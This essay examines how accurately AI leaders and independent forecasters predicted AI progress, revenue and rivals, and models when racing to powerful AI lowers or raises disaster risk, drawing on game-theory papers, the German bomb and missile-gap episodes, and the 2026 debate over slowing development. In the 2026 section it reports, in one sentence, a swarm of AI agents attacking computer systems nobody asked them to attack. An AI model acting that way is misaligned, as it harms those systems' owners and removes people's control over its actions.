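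Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. A lack of skill does not explain these groups' errors, since both easily outscored educated members of the public. As individuals, however, they failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend.

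Someone in 2022 who dismissed the enthusiasm of AI companies and trusted the best independent forecasters would have underestimated progress by more than the companies overestimated it. Sutskever's 2017 claims about theorems and programming contests came true, though years late. The superforecasters nearly ruled out an achievement that came three years after their forecast.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran several earlier contests between 2021 and 2023 on how well AI would do on standard tests. Both forecasters and experts again expected too little, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Sarma and colleagues note that results fell far out in the upper tail of the forecasts, so the forecasters' ranges were too narrow as well as too low.

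Forecasters had improved somewhat by 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly junior, who found it through a newsletter and social media. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were nearly exact on two technical tests. On one, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected a top score of 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were somewhat too high on a test of fixing software, forecasting 88% against an actual 81%, and too low on a test of hacking, forecasting 62% against an actual 82%.

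The survey's respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion. It reached $30.4 billion, a size error of 1.9. Part of the gap arose because the survey gave respondents a starting figure that was several months old. But many reasoned that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. The respondents underestimated this growth even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone and had nothing to gain from a low forecast.

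Forecasts of technical progress may already be falling behind again. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result so far was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a new measurement of Anthropic's Mythos model, published before the survey closed, was 3.1 hours. Within three weeks of the question, AI had made most of the progress the median expert expected by the end of the year.

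### Executives and founders in other industries

Overconfidence among executives is much older than the AI industry. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), a large study, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked American finance chiefs every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011 to predict the return on the S&P 500 share index over the following year. Each gave a best guess, a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures therefore formed an 80% range, which should have contained the actual return eight times out of ten.

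The actual return fell within the forecast range in 36.3% of 13,346 forecasts, and even in the calmest quarters in only 59%. The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, but a range matching the spread of actual yearly returns would have been 42.2 points wide. Only 3.4% of the ranges were that wide.

Overconfidence alone, without any optimism, can explain why the finance chiefs' ranges missed so often. If returns follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the centre. A range about a third as wide extends only 0.44 and would contain 34% of outcomes even if its centre were exactly right.

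Ben-David and colleagues call this overprecision and distinguish it from optimism, or expecting too good a result. Finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave them for their own companies' projects. Their companies invested and borrowed more, though the study could not show that overprecision was the cause. Its main weakness is that only 5% to 8% of those invited responded in a typical quarter. Share prices are also hard to predict and were not the respondents' main business.

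A later study, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), followed individual finance chiefs over time, using 14,800 forecasts. It found no bias in their average prediction, but the ranges they gave were far too narrow. Executives widened their ranges after a miss, but not by enough.

Founders are more plainly optimistic. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently started or bought a business. Of these, 81% put their odds of success at seven in ten or better, and 33% at ten in ten. On average, they gave their own business 8.1 in ten but "any business like yours" 5.9. Earlier studies had found that half or more of new businesses closed or changed hands within five years, though that is a harsh benchmark because it includes businesses sold at a profit. It is more telling that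 badly prepared owners were just as hopeful as well-prepared ones. Experience, education and capital together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds they gave.

In 1999, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether such beliefs push too many competitors into a market. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) describes the game. Players start each round with $10 and decide, without consulting one another, whether to enter a market that has room for *c* of them. The top *c* entrants share $50, and every other entrant loses the $10. If *n* players enter and *n* is at least *c*, their total profit is 50 − 10(*n* − *c*) dollars, which falls to zero when there are five more entrants than the market has room for. Chance decides the ranking in some rounds, and a quiz or set of puzzles decides it in others.

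Camerer and Lovallo found that more players entered when skill decided the ranking, especially among those who had volunteered knowing that skill would count. Those volunteers seemed to forget that everyone else in the room had also volunteered because they thought they were good. Players often entered even when they predicted that many others would, so they were not simply underestimating the number of competitors.

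The experiment is a weak basis for explaining why one AI company after another was founded. Most of its sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka repeated it with 59 men and 59 women and could not reproduce the main result. Volunteers who knew that skill would count entered less often, not more. A second version, based on adding numbers, also showed no effect.

Selection is another reason for caution about founders. Suppose people overestimate their own ability as often as they underestimate it, and start a company only if their estimate is high enough. The founders will include many who overestimated themselves, while those who underestimated themselves will have stayed out. As a group, the founders will look overconfident even though nobody in the population was biased.

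### Which explanation fits the AI record?

If the incentive to persuade shapes forecasts, their errors should tend to help the speaker. The 13 projections of revenue and cash burn are a fair test of this, because a company raising money wants to show high revenue and low burn. Five projections erred in that direction. Four of them underestimated OpenAI's cash burn, and one overestimated its revenue. The other eight made the company look worse than it turned out to be, seven of them by underestimating revenue.

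A company might deliberately aim low so that it can beat its own forecast. That could account for a revenue forecast that was 20% too low, but hardly for one that was too low by a factor of four or five, because a higher forecast would have got the company a better price for its shares. Incentives better explain the $1 billion pledge and leaders' habit of calling the race over when they were ahead. They also influence which claims leaders make in public, which a count of grades cannot measure.

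Overprecision fits the record much better than optimism does. Claims made without qualification came true half the time, and the errors ran in both directions. Optimism also doesn't fit the revenue figures, and Musk was too pessimistic about OpenAI. Direct evidence of overprecision is scarce because leaders rarely give a range. Anthropic's 2025 revenue beat even the optimistic case it had given investors that February. Amodei did better with his November 2024 estimate of training costs. He allowed for an error of a factor of three, and public estimates fell within that range.

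The psychologists' idea of an inside view applies mainly to technical promises. Someone taking this view focuses on the details of their own project and ignores how long similar projects took. According to Nesta's *Optimism and Entrepreneurship*, founders take a fairly realistic outside view of similar businesses but judge their own by its particular ideas and talents. This fits Brockman's forecast of three years to solve safety and Sutskever's of three years to solve robotics. The idea is less useful for explaining the revenue forecasts, which would have been less accurate if based on similar companies, because almost no company had ever grown that fast.

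The speed of change in the field explains the size of the errors better than anything else. If a forecaster expects revenue to triple each year and it grows 4.8-fold, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and 2.6 after two, without any vanity or dishonesty. Outsiders without a stake made the same kind of error in the same direction, on revenue in 2025 and on technical progress before that. But rapid change does not explain why the leaders sounded certain. People who know that their industry is unpredictable can say so, and most of the leaders did not. Most likely, the speed of change made the forecasts inaccurate and overprecision made them overconfident, while incentives and inside planning added to particular errors.

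The most useful evidence for separating these causes would be a set of 80% ranges from AI leaders and independent forecasters for the same quantities on the same day. If both groups' ranges failed equally often, the cause would be the difficulty of forecasting in this field. If only the leaders' ranges failed, the cause would be their temperament or their interests. Sealing some of the leaders' answers until the deadline would help separate those two, because a sealed forecast can't be used to persuade anyone. A leader who gave wide ranges in the sealed version and a confident figure in public would be using the public figure to persuade.

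Nadella heard in early 2018 that Musk was talking up OpenAI's progress to outsiders while warning its founders of failure. This hints that AI leaders may give outsiders and colleagues different forecasts. It is hearsay about one man, but emails and board papers from other companies could show how common the practice is.

Researchers could test for the inside view by asking leaders to forecast a competitor's project as well as their own. If the inside view is at work, the dates should be too early only for their own projects. Researchers could also ask the same leaders every year, as Boutros and colleagues did with finance chiefs. Leaders who had only been surprised by a new industry should widen their ranges after each miss until about eight in ten results fell inside. If the ranges stayed narrow through several misses, the speed of the field would no longer explain why they were too narrow.

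## What misjudged forecasts do to the case for racing

A leader can misjudge a rival badly and still make the right decision, because a wrong forecast does harm only when a better one would have led to a different choice. A small model shows when that happens. Its probabilities are illustrative, and it covers only the risk of disaster, not profits or the benefits of AI.

### A worked decision

A developer can work slowly and carefully, or it can race. A rival reaches powerful AI first with probability *p* if the developer goes slowly and 0.2 if it races. The risk of disaster is 0.30 if the rival arrives first, 0.05 if the developer arrives first after going slowly, and 0.15 if it arrives first after racing.

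Racing therefore carries a total risk of 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.18. Going slowly carries a risk of 0.30*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.25*p*. Racing is safer only if *p* is above 0.52.

A leader who believes that *p* is 0.9 expects a risk of 0.275 from going slowly, so racing seems to cut the risk by about a third. If *p* is really 0.3, going slowly carries a risk of only 0.125, and racing raises it by 44%. Exaggerating *p* does no harm if the estimate and the true value are on the same side of 0.52, so a leader who says 0.9 when *p* is really 0.6 should still race.

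The rival may also react to the developer's racing by cutting corners itself. If that raises the risk if the rival arrives first to 0.40, from 0.30, then racing carries a risk of 0.20 and the threshold for *p* rises to 0.60. If the rival also speeds up and keeps a 0.35 chance of winning, the threshold rises to 0.75.

Only half of the AI leaders' flat claims came true. At that rate, a listener who hears a leader say flatly that a rival will get there first should put *p* at about 0.5. The risks are then almost equal, at 0.175 for going slowly and 0.18 for racing. This is a rough guide because most of those claims were about other subjects, but it suggests that a leader's confidence alone should not settle the choice.

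*p* also depends on how long the developer delays. A rival that is seven months behind has little chance of overtaking if the delay is three months, but a good chance if it is two years. The warning that a rival will win "if we slow down" therefore means little without the length of the delay.

### Errors in the other premises

The race argument has five premises, and *p* represents only one of them, that a rival is close. The table changes one premise at a time and holds the other figures fixed.

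| Premise | What is true instead | When racing is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it anyway | If the developer stays out, a rival builds it with probability *q* | Safer than staying out if *q* is above 0.60 |
| A rival is close | *p* is lower than the leader believes | *p* above 0.52 |
| More capital decides who wins | Racing leaves the rival a 0.5 chance instead of 0.2 | *p* above 0.70 |
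| The first to arrive keeps the lead | Both systems come into use, whoever is first | Never |
| We would be more careful | The rival's risk is 0.15, the same as ours in haste | Never |

The first row matters most to people who have not yet started a company. They need to know how likely others are to build the technology within the next decade or two, and how much sooner it would arrive with one more company working on it.

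Spending has less effect than its supporters might expect. Even if it guaranteed victory, racing would be safer only if *p* exceeded 0.40, because the developer would still have rushed. If spending only reduced a rival's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.85, racing would be slightly worse than going slowly.

If the winner cannot stop the other system from being used, the world faces both risks. Assuming they are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.335 when the developer is careful and 1 − 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.405 when it hurries. Racing then only adds risk. A defender of racing could reply that a careful winner would use its head start to build defences or share safety methods, which is reasonable if the head start is long.

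The case for racing can therefore fail, whatever the value of *p*, if leaders are wrong about how long a lead lasts or who is more careful. But most of their checkable forecasts are about money and rivals' progress, and an error in those changes the decision only if it crosses a threshold.

### What formal models add

In this model the rival's risk is a fixed number, but in a real race each side decides how careful to be after considering the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes such a race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

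A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

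| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters more (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own progress nor their rivals'. Knowing both can be more or less dangerous than knowing only their own, depending on the enmity between teams and how much skill matters.

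When both teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. To overtake a leader who is ahead by *Δ* and has chosen safety level *s*, the second team must choose a safety level more than *Δ* below *s*, which would give it a payoff of at most *s* − *Δ*. Losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the share of the payoff a team loses when its rival wins. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *Δ*/*e*, or to complete safety if the gap is large enough. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

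The teams in this model may lack information, but they never believe anything false. A false belief is easy to add to the model. With an enmity of 1, a team that is ahead by 0.8 can choose a safety level of 0.8 and still win. If it believes its lead is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the disaster risk rises from 20% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the best score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their two-state model, the state whose performance is better by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50.

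They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small gain from cutting corners is then more likely to bring victory. They also find that publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but to sacrifice safety if they turn out to be close. In one case with high enmity, public information becomes the more dangerous condition once *m* exceeds about 6.

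The Space Race shows the danger of a visible, close rival. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme low priority, launched one four months later.

A leader who overestimates how much finishing first matters will take large risks to slightly improve the odds of doing so. First place in AI rankings changed within weeks in late 2026, which suggests that small leads in current models matter little. Small leads could matter more in the final stretch to much more powerful AI, particularly if AI systems do most of the research.

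Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's system can contribute to a disaster. When both states' safety counts equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's safety counts. A state gains less from its own caution if the other can cause the disaster anyway. So if the winner cannot stop others from building such systems, racing is pointless and everyone also has less reason to be careful.

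Neither model supports deliberate secrecy as a general policy. In both, each side chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot respond to the other's choice. But companies release new AI systems every few months, and in a repeated contest information can also help rivals cooperate.

### The German atomic bomb

The Allies raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was barely competing. Their intelligence services believed the German project was well ahead of the American one, according to a University of Maryland dissertation by Houghton. But by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. In a student thesis, Preston (2017) attributes the Allied effort to fear of the worst case and the uncertainty left by fragmentary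 intelligence.

The Americans corrected their mistake in November 1944, when the Alsos Mission, a search for German nuclear research, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes a later observation by Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the mission's scientific side and found the documents, that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

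The programme did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after learning that Germany had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The United States was still fighting Japan, and it had already built the factories. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Edward Teller, another physicist on the project, had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had privately urged a delay for more calculations. The team showed that ignition was very improbable, but Teller and others remained worried until after the test in July 1945. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt in 1939 about a possible German bomb, as saying that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

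The decision to start the bomb project may still have been right. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have carried a far higher risk than the 0.30 in the worked example. With a risk of 0.80, racing is safer whenever *p* exceeds 0.31, so even a moderate chance of a German bomb could have justified the project. This defence is much stronger for 1942 than for the months after November 1944, when the original reason for hurrying had gone.

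After overestimating one rival, American intelligence underestimated the next, the Soviet Union. Houghton writes that officials and scientists had expected a Soviet bomb no earlier than 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American agencies disagreed about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have, but all their forecasts were too high. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, prepared for a senior CIA official in May 1961, gives the previous year's forecasts. The later estimates come from documents the State Department has since published.

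| Estimate made in | Source | Soviet missiles ready to launch, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 | – |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force dissent | About 50 | About 250 |
| October 1963 | Joint estimate | – | 105–120 |

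The September estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), made a "sharp downward revision" after new intelligence identified launch sites. Even its low figure may have been too high, since Emery-Xu and colleagues put the Soviet total at four missiles, compared with 40 American ones. By that count, the CIA's forecast was almost 40 times too high.

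The agencies also forecast well once they had better evidence. They predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and a later State Department document gives 105 to 120 for that October. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, had the highest figure each time, and its figure was still double the true number after the correction. Its officers may have been sincere, but, like an executive who wants a bigger budget, they stood to gain from a strong rival.

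The United States did not slow down in this case either. By 1965 it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, about 25 times as many as when it learned that the gap did not exist. The false forecast was only one cause of the build-up. The corrected estimate still predicted rapid Soviet growth, and American planners wanted enough missiles to survive a surprise attack. Still, the episode shows that a government can continue a build-up it began because it thought it was behind, even after learning that it is far ahead.

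Khrushchev's boast was itself a mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet leaders hoped the Americans would believe they were hopelessly behind and give up. But the Soviet Union did not prove its claim, so the Americans could not tell whether it was true, and they responded by building more.

Historians study these two cases partly because the errors were so large, so the cases do not show how often governments overestimate rivals. They do show that governments may correct a forecast too late to change the programme that the forecast helped to start. AI companies could also correct their forecasts too late, because they have signed data-centre contracts that commit them to pay for computing capacity years ahead.

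### The defence of overestimating a rival

The best argument for racing on an uncertain forecast is that going slowly by mistake can add more risk than racing by mistake. In the worked example, going slowly when *p* is really 0.9 adds 0.095 to the risk of disaster, while racing when it is really 0.3 adds 0.055. A leader who thinks *p* must be either 0.3 or 0.9 should race if there is more than a 37% chance that it is 0.9. It can therefore be sensible to prepare for a close rival even if the rival is probably not close.

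Musk's 2016 rule of overestimating competitors can be read as a version of this argument. But the 37% threshold already includes the greater harm of being overtaken, so a leader who also inflates the estimate counts that harm twice. A leader who thinks there is a 25% chance of a close rival, and doubles it to 50% to be safe, will cross the threshold and race at a risk of 0.18, when going slowly would have carried an expected risk of about 0.16.

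If racing makes the rival in this example hastier and raises its risk to 0.40, overestimating and underestimating each add 0.075. The threshold becomes 50%, and the leader no longer has a reason to favor overestimating.

Musk drew fairly harmless conclusions from his rule in 2016. In the same email, published by OpenAI, he told his colleagues to work with "a high sense of urgency" and to look harder for the best people rather than rush to hire weak ones. Overestimating a competitor does much more harm when a lab responds by shortening safety tests than when it responds with a better job offer.

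The strongest evidence for those who worried about rivals is that rivals did appear. DeepSeek, xAI and a recovering Google all caught up with models that had been ahead of theirs, so anyone who assumed that competitors would stay far behind would have been wrong repeatedly. Independent forecasters had also expected slower progress.

But the same evidence weakens another part of the argument for racing. If a competitor can catch up in months, a lead is worth less, and winning does little to keep a careless developer's system out of use. Many of these rivals also copied a leader's methods, so their speed is weak evidence that they would overtake a leader that slowed down slightly.

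Uncertainty can also justify hedging, which means preparing in ways that keep both choices open. A company could reserve computing capacity, protect its models from theft and pay for better information about rivals without releasing anything sooner. In the worked example, suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Racing regardless of *p* carries a risk of 0.18. Learning the true value before choosing lowers the average risk to about 0.15, a reduction of roughly 15%.

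A company that builds data centres as a hedge may still alarm rivals, who can see the buildings but not the intention to use them slowly. The missile build-up also suggests that organisations find uses for capacity once they have it. A hedge is safer if the company sets out in advance what evidence would make it speed up or slow down, and lets outsiders check.

### Forecasts that start the race they predict

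Altman argued in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AI first, and OpenAI, which he helped found, became Google's main competitor. Fear of Google also helped persuade Microsoft to invest in OpenAI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that some OpenAI researchers, alarmed by the company's pace, left to found Anthropic. Musk later started xAI. Each new competitor was responding to existing rivals and gave them another reason to hurry.

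Founders who make the race argument usually believe that their own company would be more careful than the others. If each believes this, most of them must be wrong, because at most one company can be the most careful. Suppose two developers are equally careful, and each has a risk of 0.05 if it works slowly and 0.15 if it hurries. If each believes that the other's risk is 0.30 and that *p* is 0.9, both will race, and the true risk will be 0.15 instead of the 0.05 it would have been if both had worked slowly.

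*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how expectations can decide the outcome even when nobody is mistaken about the danger. In the paper's model, two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to advance, while safety work improves at a steady but slower rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

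If the risk is low enough, the firms race. If it is high, pacing replaces racing as the equilibrium, and the leader stops at some point to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria. Each firm then does what it expects the other to do, so a widely believed forecast of a race can cause one, and a believable forecast of restraint can prevent it.

In a simple case, both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race, and safety work advances at half their top speed. Both firms would then earn more by pacing together if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh leave out the harm to everyone else, so a firm that cared about the public would want to slow down at a lower risk.

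Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm can keep new capabilities secret until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so breaking an agreement becomes more tempting. *Racing to Ruin*, another model from 2026, describes firms that would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When these firms cannot observe one another well, each waits for the others to stop first.

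In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams compete in a single contest, and learning that a rival is close encourages a team to cut corners. AI companies are in a continuing contest, where seeing what a rival does makes it possible to reward restraint and respond to cheating. Their contest would become more like a single one if they came to believe that the next AI model would decide it.

Forecasts about countries can have the same effect. Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. In 2017, Musk cited China's plans as a reason to change course and warned that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". If he was right about theft, faster work at OpenAI would also have sped up China's progress.

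A large lead could be dangerous too. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. This warning is also a forecast, and it is no easier to test than the forecasts the paper criticises.

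Forecasting a race does not always provoke a rival to compete. The Manhattan Project was secret, and the fear behind it did not push Germany into a larger bomb programme. AI companies, by contrast, announce their budgets and models publicly. Once a competitor has responded, it is hard to tell whether the original forecast was perceptive or caused the competition it predicted.

### The argument over slowing down in 2026

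The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has made the case for racing in its strongest form. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*). His conclusion depends on how long a Chinese lead would last and what China could do with it, which are the details Bauschard asks for. A country could lead in models but trail in factories, energy or drones, and a lead in models might disappear with the next release.

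Amodei's position on slowing down has changed. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". But Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, that companies must now slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He still thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

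He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others.

Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects might pull ahead. Bauschard discusses this limit at length. In the worked example, the limit is meant to keep *p* low by keeping the delay short enough. It also makes safety policy depend on the size of the lead, which varies greatly with the method of measurement.

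Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on safety. The American lead has averaged seven months since 2023, so his limit would not allow a delay that long unless the lead grew or China also slowed down. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". A lead that long would provide the time, if the forecast is right and the company then chooses to use it for safety.

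ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions Anthropic's assumption that the next two years will decide the contest, and notes that Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025. His forecast then was for 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's later paper concerns 2028. A delay of about a year is small for this field, but a deadline that keeps moving can be used to justify racing indefinitely.

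Others think America can afford to slow down because its real advantage is computing power. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI systems take over more research, more compute means more researchers and experiments, so a country with more of it could recover lost time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* converts a tenfold advantage into a lead of one to two years, much longer than the measured gap between released models.

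According to Parrack, the argument could fail if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, if export controls broke down, or if America lost its lead by accident. It is also uncertain how much time a lead in compute provides, since DeepSeek stayed within months of companies with far more chips.

Opponents of a slowdown are not persuaded. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that winning is what counts. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said America would lose its edge under a moratorium. However, a short delay or a limit on the rate of progress is not a moratorium, and whether a rival can overtake depends largely on the length of the delay.

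Qi's article, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes experts who see Amodei's plan and Johnson's objection as two ways to contain China. The newspaper has its own reasons to publish that view, but the reaction matters because Amodei's third step needs Beijing's cooperation. Beijing has less reason to join a slowdown if it sees the plan as a way to stay ahead of China.

The companies that want to slow down have interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained contest for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but notes that Anthropic was winning that contest when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it down. A leading company gains if everyone's position is frozen, just as a trailing company gains from warnings that it must be allowed to catch up. That interest does not make Amodei wrong about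 the danger, and he had asked for outside checks on Anthropic as well as its competitors.

Self-interest could still support a broader agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they do. Each country may prefer a moratorium, depending on the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether the technology is possible. A leader who exaggerates that advantage or the certainty of success makes a moratorium look less attractive than it is.

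In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Outside evaluators working inside American companies would replace some of the executives' guesses about one another with evidence. Amodei's first step would not put such evaluators inside Chinese companies, so estimates of *p* for the contest between countries would still rest mainly on published models, intelligence and forecasts.
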